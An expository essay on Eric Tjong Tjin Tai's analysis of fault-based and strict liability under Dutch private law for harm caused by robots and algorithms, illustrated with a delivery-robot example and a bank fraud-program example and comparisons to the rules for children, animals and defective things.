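# Eric Tjong Tjin Tai on strict and fault-based liability for harm by autonomous systems

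## The question and the Dutch rules behind it

Eric Tjong Tjin Tai is professor of private law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Between 2016 and 2022 he published a series of texts on who must pay when a robot or an algorithm causes damage. Under private law, which governs claims between people and companies, the victim usually gets monetary compensation if somebody else is liable. Autonomous systems, meaning robots or computer programs that act without a person deciding each step, make it hard to find somebody who is liable. The owner did not choose the movement or decision that caused the harm, and often could not have predicted it.

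Dutch law can hold a person liable for damage in two ways. Under fault-based liability, or negligence, a person is liable for damage caused by their own careless act or omission. Under strict liability (in Dutch, *risicoaansprakelijkheid*), a person is liable because of their relation to the source of the damage, without proof that they were at fault. For instance, a parent can be strictly liable for what a young child does, and a dog's owner for its bite. Tjong Tjin Tai asks how far each kind of liability extends when the source of the damage is an autonomous system.

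### His background and his texts

Eric Tjong Tjin Tai trained as a computer science engineer in Delft and later studied philosophy and then law at the University of Amsterdam. He also worked as a systems analyst for six years. According to Tilburg University, he was an advocate at the firm Pels Rijcken & Droogleever Fortuijn from 1998 to 2007, specialising in Supreme Court litigation and in IT and intellectual property. He completed a doctorate in Amsterdam in 2007 with a thesis on duties of care and the ethics of care, a strand of moral philosophy that starts from what people owe to those who depend on them. He moved to Tilburg the same year and became a professor in 2010.

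The thesis is directly relevant to robots. A duty of care is the precautions that the law expects of a person in given circumstances, and fault-based liability usually depends on whether the person took them. Tjong Tjin Tai also wrote about the older law on animals, in a case note on a 2011 Supreme Court judgment about a horse called Loretta. Kolder (2018) cites the note in *De positie van de ‘bewaarder’ van een schadeveroorzakend dier*, an article on people who look after an animal that causes damage.

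Tjong Tjin Tai published his first text on the subject, written with Boesten, in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* (NJB) in March 2016. *Aansprakelijkheid, zelfrijdende auto’s en andere zelfbesturende objecten* (Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten, 2016) analyses the grounds on which the victim of an accident with a self-driving car or another self-steering object can claim. In the same year he wrote a report for the Dutch lawyers' association, the Nederlandse Juristen-Vereniging. That report, *Privaatrecht voor de homo digitalis* (2016), deals mainly with the ownership, use and protection of data. It covers liability for harm by digital objects only in a short passage, which he describes as a sketch.

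Tjong Tjin Tai gave two texts from 2017 the title "Liability for robots and algorithms". *Aansprakelijkheid voor robots en algoritmes* (2017) is a ten-page article on Dutch law, with comparative notes, in the *Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Handelsrecht* (NTHR), a Dutch journal of commercial law. The other text is a lecture of 12 May 2017, which exists as a set of slides with headings, diagrams and quoted statutes. The slides are an outline, so when a point appears only there, they show which ideas he presented together but not always how he would have defended them.

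The two later texts are in English. *Liability for (semi-)autonomous systems* (2018) is a comparative overview in a research handbook on data science and law that he edited with Vanessa Mak and Anna Berlee. *Liability for AI Decision-Making* (2022) is a chapter in a Cambridge handbook. In it, he assesses the state of the law after a decade of fast growth in practical AI and tries to advance the discussion.

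### Two examples

The following example does not come from his texts. A shop owns a delivery robot. On its way to a customer, the robot swerves on the pavement and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The shop had kept the robot in good repair, and its staff had followed the instructions. Another firm wrote the software that steers the robot. Nobody made an identifiable mistake, but the pedestrian has medical bills and has lost a month's earnings.

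In a variant involving only software, a bank uses a program, again from another firm, to stop payments that look like fraud. The program wrongly blocks a customer's payments, so the customer cannot pay a supplier in time and loses an order. Here too, nobody made an identifiable mistake.

(Dutch traffic law has a rule of its own for motor vehicles, art. 185 of the Road Traffic Act. Whether it would cover a pavement robot is a side issue, and the robot example leaves it out so as to test the general rules.)

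### Person, system, effect

In his 2017 lecture, known here only from the slides, Tjong Tjin Tai used a very simple diagram with a human actor at one end and an effect at the other. Later versions put an algorithm, then a child, and then a robot between them. The lecture opened with *Westworld*, the television series about humanlike androids, and moved on to modern robots and then to algorithms, so whatever is in the middle of the diagram does not need a body.

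When someone throws a stone through a window, nothing of legal relevance comes between the person and the damage, so a court only has to judge the throw. When a system comes between the person and the effect, a court could take either of two approaches, which the slides call A and B. Approach A is fault-based liability. It looks at what the person did or failed to do with the system before it caused the harm, and the slides tie it to the person's own duty of care. Approach B, strict liability, combines the person's relation to the object with undesirable "behaviour" by the object (the quotation marks are Tjong Tjin Tai's).

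The choice changes what the pedestrian has to prove. Under approach A she must show that the shop should have done something differently, such as testing the robot longer or watching it more closely. The facts of the example make that difficult, though how difficult depends on how much care a court demands. Under approach B she would point to the shop's relation to the robot and to the swerve itself, and the shop's good maintenance would matter much less.

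Both approaches hold a person liable, not the robot. A company counts as a person here, so "human actor" is a little too narrow. *Privaatrecht voor de homo digitalis* takes a similar view of bots, which are programs that act on their own online. According to the book, even when a bot has opened an account automatically, a legal subject is responsible for the bot, meaning a human being or an organisation that can have rights and duties.

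This division is much older than computers. In his slides, Tjong Tjin Tai quotes the previous Dutch Civil Code, which applied until 1992. Art. 1402 made people responsible for damage caused by their negligence or carelessness as well as by their acts. Art. 1403 extended this to damage caused by people they were liable for and by things under their supervision. The question is whether an autonomous system belongs with those people and things, or whether its owner should be liable only for their own carelessness.

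### The map of Dutch rules

The present Civil Code (*Burgerlijk Wetboek*, BW) keeps the division. Art. 6:162 sets out the general fault rule. The victim must show an unlawful act or omission, damage, and a causal link between them. The act must also be attributable to the person who committed it, normally because he was at fault. Conduct can be unlawful without breaking any statute if it falls short of the unwritten standards of proper behaviour in society. This is an open norm, meaning that judges decide what it requires case by case, so it can apply to robots without any change in the text.

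Strict liability works from a list. Arnoud Engelfriet, who writes on legal technology for the Dutch trade site Advocatie, observes that in theory the answer is simple: the legislature writes the liability into the law, as it has already done for pets, assistants and minor children. The entries that matter for autonomous systems are these:

| Source of the damage | Article | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
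| A child under fourteen | 6:169 BW | The parent or guardian |
| An auxiliary, such as an employee or contractor, who commits a fault | 6:170 and 6:171 BW | The employer, or the business that hired the contractor |
| A defective movable thing | 6:173 BW | The possessor |
| An animal | 6:179 BW | The possessor |
| A thing or animal in use by a business | 6:181 BW | The business user, in the possessor's place |
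| A defective product | 6:185 BW | The producer |

The possessor is the person who holds a thing or animal as his own, usually its owner. In the robot example the shop is both possessor and business user, so art. 6:181 does not change who is liable. If the shop had leased the robot, the leasing company would be the possessor, but the shop would be liable as business user. If the software firm is liable at all, it is as a producer.

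Under the heading "autonomous objects", the lecture slides list children, animals and things from this map, each with a question mark or an article number, but leave out auxiliaries.

Each article on strict liability sets its own conditions, and several end in an "unless" clause that frees the possessor in certain cases. Klaas Aantjes explains that the victim must in principle state and prove the conditions for strict liability, while the possessor must do so for the "unless" clause. The pedestrian therefore does not have to find a careless employee, but she still has to show that the robot meets the description in the article.

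Kolder treats the articles on things, buildings, dangerous substances, animals and business users as one system, meant to let people take account of their risks and insure against them if they wished. He thinks it has not achieved this, because it is often still unclear who is liable. If that is true for horses and buildings, liability is unlikely to be clearer for a robot with an owner, a user and a separate software supplier.

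### Why a thing must be tangible

In Dutch property law a thing (*zaak*) is a tangible object that people can control. The delivery robot, with the software inside it, is a thing, but the bank's program is not. The pedestrian can therefore at least try to claim under art. 6:173, though a court may find that its conditions are not met. As written, the article does not apply to the bank's customer. The same error in the same kind of code could therefore fall under strict liability in the robot but not in the bank's program.

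Product liability had a similar limit when he wrote. *Privaatrecht voor de homo digitalis* notes that the code confined it to movable things, so extending it to data and software would require changing the law.

The line between tangible and intangible may be less firm than it looks. In that report, Tjong Tjin Tai discusses *Beeldbrigade*, a 2012 Supreme Court judgment on whether the rules for sale apply to standard software that a customer buys for a fixed sum and may use indefinitely. The court declined to say what software is in law, but it applied the rules for sale, partly because the buyer gets something individual over which he can exercise actual control, whether on a disk or as a download. Tjong Tjin Tai points out that this is close to the usual description of a thing, with only the tangibility missing.

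Tjong Tjin Tai does not conclude that software is a thing, and he warns that anyone who thinks data must resemble things before private law can protect people will not understand the digital world. He expects the open norms to be a sufficient basis for liability in general, and adds that for digital objects that can act, such as bots, the law could "perhaps" draw an analogy with the possessor's liability for movable things or animals. This is a proposal for how the law might develop, since a court would have to go beyond the list that the legislature wrote.

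The bank's customer has a further problem because, unlike the pedestrian, who was physically injured, the customer has lost only money. Dutch law allows compensation for every kind of damage, but Tjong Tjin Tai notes that it generally treats injury and damage to things more favourably than purely financial loss. For example, courts more readily attribute them to the person who caused them. Contracts and standard terms also often exclude liability for financial loss, and courts uphold most of these exclusions. He finds this difference in treatment hard to justify now that so much of what people value is digital, but he leaves open whether the law should treat the two kinds of damage exactly alike.

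His 2017 lecture, again known here only from its slides, ended by assessing 25 years of the new code. It has a specific basis for liability for movable things and open norms for what he calls active intangible objects, and he considers those norms sufficient. On that view, the bank's customer would have to start with art. 6:162 and the care the bank took over its program.

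## Negligence: what care the person behind the system owes

Under art. 6:162 the pedestrian and the bank's customer must both show that somebody took too little care. Tjong Tjin Tai's main account of what sufficient care might involve is in the slides for his 2017 lecture.

In *De bijzondere zorgplicht van de IT dienstverlener* (2024), an article on the duties of IT suppliers, he also argues that people owe care to strangers because every person and organisation is vulnerable and depends on the good conduct of others. Circumstances can create this duty without a contract. For example, the shop and the pedestrian had no agreement, but the robot's route brought them together.

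### Acts, objects and omissions

In the lecture, Tjong Tjin Tai distinguishes three ways of causing damage through carelessness. First, a person can act carelessly, like a driver who looks at his phone. Second, a person can fail to look after an object in his charge, like a landowner who leaves a rotten tree standing beside a road. Tjong Tjin Tai notes that responsibility for the object "switches on" the duty to take care, so doing nothing can be enough for liability. The third way is a pure omission, in which a person with no such responsibility for the danger fails to step in.

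Dutch courts rarely impose liability for a pure omission. In *Springtouwtje* ("little skipping rope", 1974), a man delivering bread tripped over a rope that children had stretched across a path. A child who had noticed the rope had neither removed it nor warned him. The Supreme Court held that even an adult generally has no legal duty to remove a danger for which he is not responsible, or to warn others of it, unless he has actually realised how serious it is. The court made an exception for people with a special duty of care, such as one arising from their relationship with the victim or the place.

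A passer-by who sees the delivery robot wobble, does not recognise the danger and walks on is therefore very unlikely to be liable. The shop, however, acted by sending the robot out, and it remained in charge of the robot on the way. The court limited its rule to dangers for which a person is not responsible, so the shop could not defend itself by saying that its staff had noticed nothing, as they may have had a duty to watch.

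*Springtouwtje* also gives little protection to a software firm that has sold its program, because the firm wrote the code that created the danger. Its position is harder to classify, though, since it no longer has charge of the robot and its failure to send out a correction looks like an omission.

### How far courts can stretch fault

Sending out a robot is not careless in itself, so whether someone was negligent depends largely on how strict the standard of care is. Dutch courts have made it very strict in road traffic cases, and Tjong Tjin Tai collected examples under the heading "liability in extremis".

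In the *Meppelse Ree* case of 1983, named after a roe deer near the town of Meppel, a driver called Vos reacted to a sudden emergency on the road, and an accident followed. The Supreme Court accepted that his reaction was humanly understandable but refused to find him free of all legal blame for his driving. Many decent drivers would probably have done the same, so "blame" here means falling short of a standard and implies little about the driver's character.

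Art. 185 of the Road Traffic Act, which protects pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside a motor vehicle, uses the same wording. The vehicle's owner or keeper has to pay for the damage unless he can show force majeure (*overmacht*), which means making it plausible that the driver deserves no legal blame at all. Mistakes by other road users, including the victim, help him only if they were so unlikely that the driver did not have to reckon with them. Courts do not accept a defect in the vehicle as force majeure. The defence is formally available when the driver was careful, but few owners can use it in practice.

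Tjong Tjin Tai summed up this standard as the duty of care of a "perfect driver". Such a driver would avoid many accidents that ordinary drivers cause, but not "all possible accidents". Even the strictest version of fault-based liability therefore leaves some victims without compensation.

It is unclear how to apply this standard to autonomous systems, because a driver is steering when the accident happens and the shop is not. A court could ask whether the shop behaved like a perfect owner of a robot, in which case the pedestrian would still have to identify a precaution the shop failed to take. Or it could ask whether the robot moved as a perfect driver would have moved it, in which case the swerve itself would be nearly enough to show fault. The lecture includes this second possibility, equating the system's behaviour with hypothetical human conduct, but only as a question. A court that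 took this step would still call the liability fault-based, although the shop's own care would hardly matter.

### Which precautions

For the shop's own care, Tjong Tjin Tai starts from the case law on creating danger and refers to *Kelderluik* ("cellar hatch"), a Supreme Court judgment of 1965. A man delivering soft drinks to an Amsterdam café had left a hatch in the floor open, and a customer fell through it on his way to the toilet. Courts have since used four factors from the judgment:

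- how likely it is that people will not pay enough attention
- how likely it is that an accident will follow
- how serious the consequences can be
- how much trouble it is to take precautions

People on a pavement look at shop windows and phones and do not expect to have to dodge a machine. A five-kilo robot moving at walking pace can do them little harm, but a heavier, faster one can break bones. The shop must therefore take more care with the heavier, faster robot. It must also take cheap precautions even against fairly small risks.

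The lecture then lists precautions for autonomous systems, in a few words each. The table applies them to the two examples for illustration, and those applications are not Tjong Tjin Tai's.

| Precaution | Delivery robot | Bank's fraud program |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Practice on crowded pavements as well as empty ones | Payment records that include honest customers with unusual habits |
| Learning from tests | Trial runs, with corrections before the robot meets the public | A run on old payments, to count how many honest ones it would block |
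| Thinking through scenarios | Rain, a running child, a lost satellite signal | A first payment to a new foreign supplier |
| Additional techniques | Radar or infrared alongside a camera | A second check that works in a different way |
| Limits | A maximum speed, or streets that are off limits | A maximum time for a block without human review |
| Kill switch | A stop button and a remote stop | A way to turn off automatic blocking |
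| Supervision | An employee who follows the robot on a screen | An employee who can release a payment |

The software firm controls most of the first four precautions. The shop cannot retrain the robot and may not know what training it had, but it can choose a supplier carefully, keep the robot off busy streets, watch it and stop it. Since art. 6:162 applies to everyone, the pedestrian could sue the software firm for careless testing as well as the shop for careless use.

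Tjong Tjin Tai and Koops (2015), in *Zorgplichten tegen cybercrime*, drew a similar distinction for computers infected by malicious software. They compared a careless user to a resident who leaves the front door open, and faulty software to a badly made door that anyone can open without a key. They added that ordinary people can understand and control doors more easily than computer security. The article is not about autonomous systems, but this qualification seems to apply to them even more strongly. A court can expect a bank to understand the weaknesses of its fraud program, but much less from a florist with one delivery robot.

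How much care Dutch courts will require is still largely a guess. By 2025 tens of thousands of drones, perhaps many more, were flying in the Netherlands, but there was no published ruling on the liability of a drone's pilot or possessor for injury or damage to property.

### Proving what went wrong

A strict duty of care is of little use to a victim who cannot prove that somebody breached it. A pedestrian who saw a robot swerve does not have its logs, test results or training data. Tjong Tjin Tai suggested, in one line of a slide, that courts could adjust the duty of care and use presumptions of proof.

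In Dutch procedure, a judge who applies such a presumption provisionally accepts a fact because other facts make it likely. The judge could infer from the swerve that something was wrong with the robot or its supervision. It would then be up to the shop to cast doubt on this, for instance with its maintenance records and the robot's logs. If those showed that somebody had kicked the robot just before it swerved, the presumption would no longer hold. The party that has the information therefore has to explain the accident, but careful users can still escape liability.

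Rachum-Twaig (2020) developed a more formal version of this idea. He proposed predetermined levels of care for robots that use AI, such as a duty to monitor them, built-in emergency brakes, and continuing support and software corrections. A defendant who failed to meet these levels would be liable, possibly on the basis of presumed negligence. If the defendant had met them, the victim would have to rely on the ordinary rules. The precautions are much like those in the 2017 lecture. But Rachum-Twaig thinks that negligence, strict liability and compulsory no-fault insurance are each inadequate alone, whereas Tjong Tjin Tai would let courts develop the existing standard.

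Proving that someone was careless does not prove that the carelessness caused the damage. Suppose the software firm tested its program for two weeks and should have tested it for six. It may be impossible to know whether the extra four weeks would have revealed this particular swerve. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares this uncertainty to medical malpractice cases, where it can be unclear whether better treatment would have cured the patient. He argues that courts have found ways to deal with the problem in those cases and can extend them to AI.

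### Two objections

Tjong Tjin Tai listed two objections to holding people liable in this way. The first, about autonomy, is that an algorithm has no intention and that what it does is not its user's own act. This objection is weak against ordinary negligence. The man who left the hatch open did not push the customer or intend anyone to fall. He was careless beforehand, as someone who starts a program without enough safeguards can be.

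The objection has more force when it concerns foreseeability. Herbosch describes a spam filter that learns its own rules from examples of wanted and unwanted email. A fraud program can learn in a similar way, and the bank then cannot predict which honest payments the program will block, but it can predict that some will be blocked. If the program checks a million payments, of which a thousand are fraudulent, and wrongly blocks one in a thousand honest ones, it will block about 999 honest payments. The bank does not know whose they will be, just as the delivery man did not know who would fall through the hatch.

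Intention matters for wrongs that consist partly of a state of mind, such as deliberate deception. If a sales program gives false information that no employee knew about, the victim can still accuse the company of carelessness, but deceit is much harder to establish.

The other objection comes from internet law, which under certain conditions exempts intermediaries, such as access and hosting providers, from liability for other people's information. The lecture raised the question of whether this means that nobody is liable for automatic search results, and whether the same holds for platforms. If it did, the user of any algorithm might ask for similar treatment. But the exemption covers companies that pass on or store what others have supplied. The bank uses a program to make its own decisions about its own customers, and the shop delivers its own goods. Neither resembles an intermediary,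 so the objection applies at most to a limited group of companies.

### Starting from the victim's right

So far the victim has had to find fault with somebody's conduct. Tjong Tjin Tai suggested starting instead from the right that the victim has lost. He drew on the European Union law principle of effectiveness, marked with a question mark in his diagram, which requires national law to give real protection to the rights that EU law grants. A court would then ask whether the outcome falls objectively short of what the right guarantees, and the user's precautions would matter less.

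He applies the principle of effectiveness more fully in his report from the previous year. Damages for a breach of privacy are often low, partly because the harm is hard to express in money. Tjong Tjin Tai considers it defensible that effective protection of privacy, a right based on European rules, requires more substantial compensation. He cites *Von Colson*, a 1984 judgment about sex discrimination, in which the European Court of Justice held that if a state chooses compensation as the sanction for discrimination, a purely nominal sum is not enough. This argument concerns the amount of damages, and using effectiveness to decide who is liable would be a further step.

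The lecture gave two examples for that step but did not elaborate on them. One is the right to be forgotten, which lets people have certain search results about them removed. When the Court of Justice recognised this right against Google in 2014, it did not matter that software had compiled the results automatically. The other is competition law, under which a dominant company can abuse its position without intending to, because the court looks at its behaviour in the market. If a pricing program sets abusive prices, the company that owns it can hardly argue in its defence that no employee chose them.

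Both examples show that the law can require a company to achieve a result when software does the work, but not that everyone harmed by software should receive damages. Removing a search result costs Google little, and competition law has its own detailed rules on what companies may do. The argument also requires a right under EU law. The bank's customer may have one, since European payment law regulates refused and late payments, but it is less clear which European right the pedestrian could rely on against the shop.

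### Whether an open standard is enough

In his 2017 article, Tjong Tjin Tai also considered the Civil Code's open norms sufficient. Hijink (2019), in *Robots in de boardroom*, quotes the article's conclusion that the Code already contains the elements of an acceptable regime for robots and algorithms. Hijink agrees and treats liability for a robot on a company's board as a technical legal problem that can be solved.

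Others have since reached similar conclusions. Van Kolfschooten and Wijne (2024), in *Diagnosticeren met AI en de aansprakelijkheid van hulpverleners*, found that claims for damage from AI in medical diagnosis do not differ fundamentally from claims about ordinary technology. In English law, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, takes the view that nothing in the concept of negligence excludes harm by AI, but that outcomes will depend heavily on the facts.

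Herbosch defends existing tort law on economic grounds, by asking which rules would benefit society most. He argues that AI agents, AI systems that work with little or no human oversight, largely resemble traditional products. He thinks the law needs targeted changes for systems that are especially complex or opaque, and for those whose benefits go largely to outsiders. He also separates people who choose to rely on AI, such as the driver of a self-driving car, from people who do not, such as a patient who does not know that the hospital uses it. The pedestrian is clearly in the second group. The bank's customer is somewhere in between, because he chose the bank but not its program.

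Hopman disagrees with the optimists in *Aansprakelijkheid voor schade veroorzaakt door een zelfrijdende auto*. He sees fundamental problems in applying the Dutch rules on traffic and product liability to self-driving cars, and argues that these rules will not protect victims well. His criticism is not aimed at art. 6:162, but it is a useful warning that a victim may be unable to win a case even when a rule can cover it.

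Under an ordinary standard of care, the pedestrian will probably lose, because the shop maintained its robot and followed the instructions. She has a better chance if the shop let a heavy robot run at full speed through a crowd, or if the judge presumes carelessness and the shop cannot explain the swerve. If the shop and the software firm both took every precaution a court could reasonably demand, she has no claim under art. 6:162 and needs a strict liability rule.

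Fault-based liability matters more for software without a body, because the strict rule for things does not apply to it. *Liability for AI Decision-Making* (2022) takes decisions as its subject, and Herbosch points out that only a small fraction of AI uses involve physical harm. Tjong Tjin Tai had already noted in 2016 that poor data can lead to wrong decisions, and that wrong medical data could even injure people.

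The bank's customer also has a contract with the bank, so a court may look there first for the duty of care and for any clause that excludes liability. In either contract or negligence, the mistaken block alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because the bank has to stop fraud and a program that never blocked an honest payment would let many fraudulent ones through. How the bank responded in the hours after the block may matter more. If the customer called and nobody at the bank could review the decision or release the money, he can point to a failure of supervision that has little to do with how the program works.

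## Strict liability: comparisons with children, auxiliaries, animals and things

If negligence fails, the pedestrian has to rely on strict liability, which requires that the shop have a relation to the robot and that the robot's "behaviour" be undesirable. The shop owns and uses the robot, so the relation is easy to show. It is harder to show that the behaviour was undesirable, because a court needs some standard for judging a swerve by a machine that cannot be at fault.

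Dutch law already has such standards for young children and animals, which cannot be at fault in the legal sense either. In his 2017 lecture, Tjong Tjin Tai compared robots with both, and with ordinary things. The account of his comparisons below relies only on the lecture slides, except where another source is named.

### Children

Under art. 6:169, a parent or guardian is liable for damage that a child under fourteen causes to someone else. The child must have done something, not merely failed to act, and the law must be able to hold that act against the child if the child's age is disregarded. The Supreme Court explained in 2004 that courts should ask whether an adult who did the same thing would be liable, ignoring the child's youth. When a six-year-old cycles into a parked car, the parents must pay if an adult who rode that way would have to, even if the child rode as well as six-year-olds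 can.

Tjong Tjin Tai explains the rule by parents' supervision of their children, which is partly meant to prevent damage. He compares the rule with the duty of supervision in the German Civil Code. Unlike Dutch parents of a child under fourteen, German parents can escape liability by showing that they supervised the child properly.

Tjong Tjin Tai described parents' liability as covering the gap between the care an average child manages and the higher level of care the law expects of an adult. If a careful adult would also have caused an accident, the victim has no claim.

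The same approach can be applied to a robot, with the care of an ordinary robot as the lower level. It also answers the objection that an algorithm has no intentions, since parents are liable despite a small child's limited understanding. But the relation between parent and child is a poor match for that between the shop and its robot, because the shop uses the robot to deliver parcels and make money. If anything, that is a stronger reason for liability.

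A court is still unlikely to stretch art. 6:169 to machines. The legislature has been careful even about which children it covers. Oldenhuis (2021), in *Onrechtmatige daad*, writes that a 2006 bill would have extended parents' liability to children up to eighteen. The lower house passed it in 2012, but the upper house rejected it in 2015.

### Auxiliaries

For a shop, an employee is a more obvious comparison than a child. If a human courier employed by the shop had knocked the pedestrian over, the shop would be liable under art. 6:170 for the courier's fault if the job made that fault more likely and the shop had authority over the conduct. Art. 6:171 has a similar rule for independent contractors who carry out work as part of the client's business. Under art. 6:76, someone who uses other people to perform a contract is liable for their conduct as if it were his own. Under all three articles,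 someone can be liable for another person's conduct without having been careless himself.

However, all three concern people, and the first two require a fault by the auxiliary. A pedestrian hit by a shop's robot is therefore worse off than one hit in the same way by its courier.

Tjong Tjin Tai does not make this comparison in his lecture, but the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, does. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), proposes that a business that uses autonomous technology as it would use a human auxiliary should be liable for it to the same extent as for the human. The technology would have to perform as well as the law expects of a human auxiliary until it outperforms people, and from then on as well as comparable technology that the business could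 be expected to use. A delivery robot that swerves less often than human couriers could then still fall short if much steadier robots were on sale.

How much this would help a victim depends on the country. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, points out that a German business is liable for its assistants, human or artificial, only if the business itself was at fault, although the German code presumes that fault. French law is stricter. If a German court treated the robot as an employee, the shop could still avoid liability by proving that it had chosen and supervised the robot carefully. If a Dutch court did the same, the shop would be liable however careful it had been.

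The difference between people and tools also matters for the bank's customer. If an employee had wrongly blocked his payments, that would count as the bank's own conduct under art. 6:76. The program is neither a person nor a thing, so art. 6:77, on unsuitable things used to perform a contract, does not cover it as written. Art. 6:77 is also more lenient, with an exception where liability would be unreasonable. ICT&health's *Wat is je aansprakelijkheid bij de inzet van zorgrobots*, on robots in health care, concludes that care providers can often use this exception when only the product failed. Because the bank promised to carry out payments, a court may count the program's error as the bank's own failure without any of these articles.

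### Animals

The possessor of an animal is liable under art. 6:179 for the damage it does, unless he would have escaped liability under the fault rules even if he had controlled its behaviour. For example, if a dog bites a robber who is attacking its owner, the owner may not be liable, because setting the dog on the robber could have been lawful self-defence.

Tjong Tjin Tai quotes a 2016 judgment in which the Supreme Court explained the rule on the ground that an animal's own energy as a living being produces unpredictable forces. He again points to a gap, here between the "care" shown by a normally trained animal and the care that the law expects of a human being. A well-trained horse can still shy at a plastic bag, and its possessor is liable for the resulting harm.

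The rule on animals fits a robot better than the rule on children does. Like the owner of a horse, the shop has put something on the street that moves by itself and can do things its owner did not foresee. Unlike a horse's behaviour, a robot's unpredictable behaviour comes from software that somebody wrote and can correct. That is a reason to consider the software firm's liability as well as the shop's, although the difference matters little to a pedestrian who only knows that the machine suddenly turned towards her.

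Tjong Tjin Tai asked whether things could have a counterpart to the animal's "own energy", but left the question open. A court would have to extend art. 6:179 to apply it to a robot, but it could use the reasoning when deciding what to expect of a robot as a thing.

### Defective things

Art. 6:173 is the only one of these rules that, as written, covers the delivery robot, but lawyers disagree about how useful it is. Van Wees (2016) writes in *Zelfrijdende auto’s, aansprakelijkheid en verzekering; over nieuwe technologie en oude discussies* that existing forms of strict liability are not easy to apply to cars that make their own decisions. In the same year, Tjong Tjin Tai and Boesten argued that art. 6:173 could, or should, apply to accidents with autonomous vehicles. De Bruin (2023) reports their argument in *Verkeersrecht en Autonome Voertuigen* and disagrees with it.

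The first paragraph of the article makes the possessor of a movable thing liable if:

1. the thing does not meet the requirements that one may set for it in the circumstances;
2. it is known that such a thing poses a special danger to people or property when it falls short in this way;
3. that danger materialises.

An "unless" clause exempts the possessor from liability if he would not have been liable under the fault rules even if he had known of the danger when it arose.

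The legislature first meant the article to cover dangerous things and then narrowed it to defective ones. Hartlief, in *De aansprakelijkheid voor zaken*, gives the example of a pistol, which is dangerous but falls under the article only if something like its safety catch does not work. The parliamentary debates distinguished the general danger that a beer bottle will hurt someone if it falls twenty metres from the special danger of a weak spot in the glass. The robot therefore falls under the article only if it is defective, however heavy and mobile it is.

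The third paragraph of art. 6:173 excludes animals, ships and aircraft. The Civil Code defines aircraft broadly, as devices that stay up through forces the air exerts on them, so the exclusion probably covers drones. If so, a shop that delivers parcels by drone cannot be strictly liable under this article, though it could be if it used a robot on the pavement. Someone hit by the drone would have to rely mainly on negligence or product liability. In his slides, Tjong Tjin Tai uses a drone as an example of a robot but quotes only the article's first paragraph.

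### Whether ignorance is a defence

De Bruin thinks art. 6:173 is of limited use for autonomous vehicles. There is no helpful case law, and he argues that an owner can very easily defend himself by saying he had no objective knowledge of the danger.

The article refers to knowledge in two places, and the defence works differently in each. The test in the "unless" clause is what would have followed if the possessor had known of the danger, whether or not he did. An early draft put this more plainly, making the user liable "as if the defect were known to him". Hartlief finds that the wording was later changed for clarity and that the substance stayed the same. On his account, ignorance of the defect is no defence, so a shop could not defend itself by saying it did not know the steering software was faulty.

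The other reference is the condition that the danger "is known", which concerns general knowledge. Hartlief explains that it does not matter whether the user himself was aware of the danger. But if nobody yet knew that such a defect could be dangerous, the possessor is not liable. De Bruin's word "objective" suggests that he has this kind of ignorance in mind. He cites, among other cases, the Supreme Court's 2010 *Wilnis* judgment, about a peat dyke that gave way in a dry summer. It mattered there what experts at the time could have known about how drought affects such dykes.

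So the defence depends on how precisely a court describes the danger. Everyone knows that a delivery robot with faulty steering can run into people, but perhaps nobody knew that this type of steering software mistakes wet tiles at dusk for an obstacle. If knowledge of the general danger is enough, the shop has no defence. If the court requires knowledge of the specific danger, owners of new kinds of systems will often escape liability, and De Bruin is right. The general description fits the present text better, since the text refers to a thing that falls short of requirements, without specifying a technical cause.

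Owners have a better defence when the defect arises just before the damage. Hartlief notes that the "unless" clause is also meant for such defects, where the possessor could not have prevented the damage even if he had known of the defect at once. De Bruin gives the example of a fully autonomous car that installs an update to its collision-avoidance software without its owner's involvement and has an accident immediately afterwards. If the update caused the accident, the owner could argue that knowing about the defect would not have helped. The shop could not use this defence if a faulty update had arrived the night before, because it could have kept the robot indoors had it known.

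### What one may require of a robot

Whether the robot is defective depends on what one may require of it. Tjong Tjin Tai offered two starting points. One is that a robot, such as a drone, should do a limited task well. The other is that a robot replaces a human and should avoid harming others as that human would. Here the slides refer to Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose first law of robotics forbids robots to injure people.

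On the first view, the shop's robot meets the requirements if it reliably brings parcels to the right door and has the usual safety features. On the second, it is compared with a courier on foot, who would also want to avoid walking into people. The second view seems better suited to a machine that shares a pavement with the public, since pedestrians have no interest in how well it delivers parcels.

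It is unclear how good the imagined human should be. De Bruin asks, in the context of product liability, whether an autonomous vehicle must drive better than an excellent driver or only as safely as an average one. Robots also make different mistakes from people. Mayrhofer mentions changes to traffic signs that are invisible to the human eye but can fool an AI system. A robot might therefore have half as many collisions as couriers and still have some that no courier would have. The robot is safe if a court looks at its whole record, but it did worse than a human would have if the court looks only at the swerve.

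### Two readings

Tjong Tjin Tai then distinguished two readings of the "requirements" in art. 6:173. The first, which he labelled "state-of-the-art", requires the utmost care to prevent defects. The label recalls the defence of producers who could not have discovered a defect with the knowledge available at the time. A robot as safe as current technology allows would meet the requirements under this reading, even if it occasionally swerves.

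The second reading comes from French law. The French Civil Code makes people responsible for damage done by things in their keeping, and the old Dutch code had almost the same sentence. The Dutch Supreme Court continued to require carelessness by the person in charge, although Hartlief quotes an older author who observed that Dutch courts readily presumed it. The French Court of Cassation, by contrast, decided in *Jand'heur* (1930) that the keeper could not escape liability by proving that he had done nothing wrong, and that the thing did not need to have a defect.

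French lawyers call this keeper the *gardien*, the person who has the use, direction and control of the thing. As Tjong Tjin Tai describes the rule, the *gardien* is fully liable for undesirable consequences, as if he had held the thing in his hand, provided that the thing was active and behaved abnormally. French courts are somewhat more favourable to victims than this suggests. They presume that a moving thing played an active part if it touched the victim, and they look for something abnormal mainly when the thing was standing still.

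The outcomes below illustrate how the readings would apply to the delivery robot, leaving aside the second paragraph of art. 6:173, which sometimes makes the producer liable instead of the possessor.

| Why the robot swerved | State-of-the-art reading | *Gardien* reading |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden crack in a wheel | Shop liable | Shop liable |
| A software error that better tests would have revealed | Shop liable | Shop liable |
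| An error that even the best available robots sometimes make | Shop probably not liable | Shop liable |
| A child ran out and the robot avoided her | Shop not liable | Shop probably not liable, since a careful person might have swerved too |

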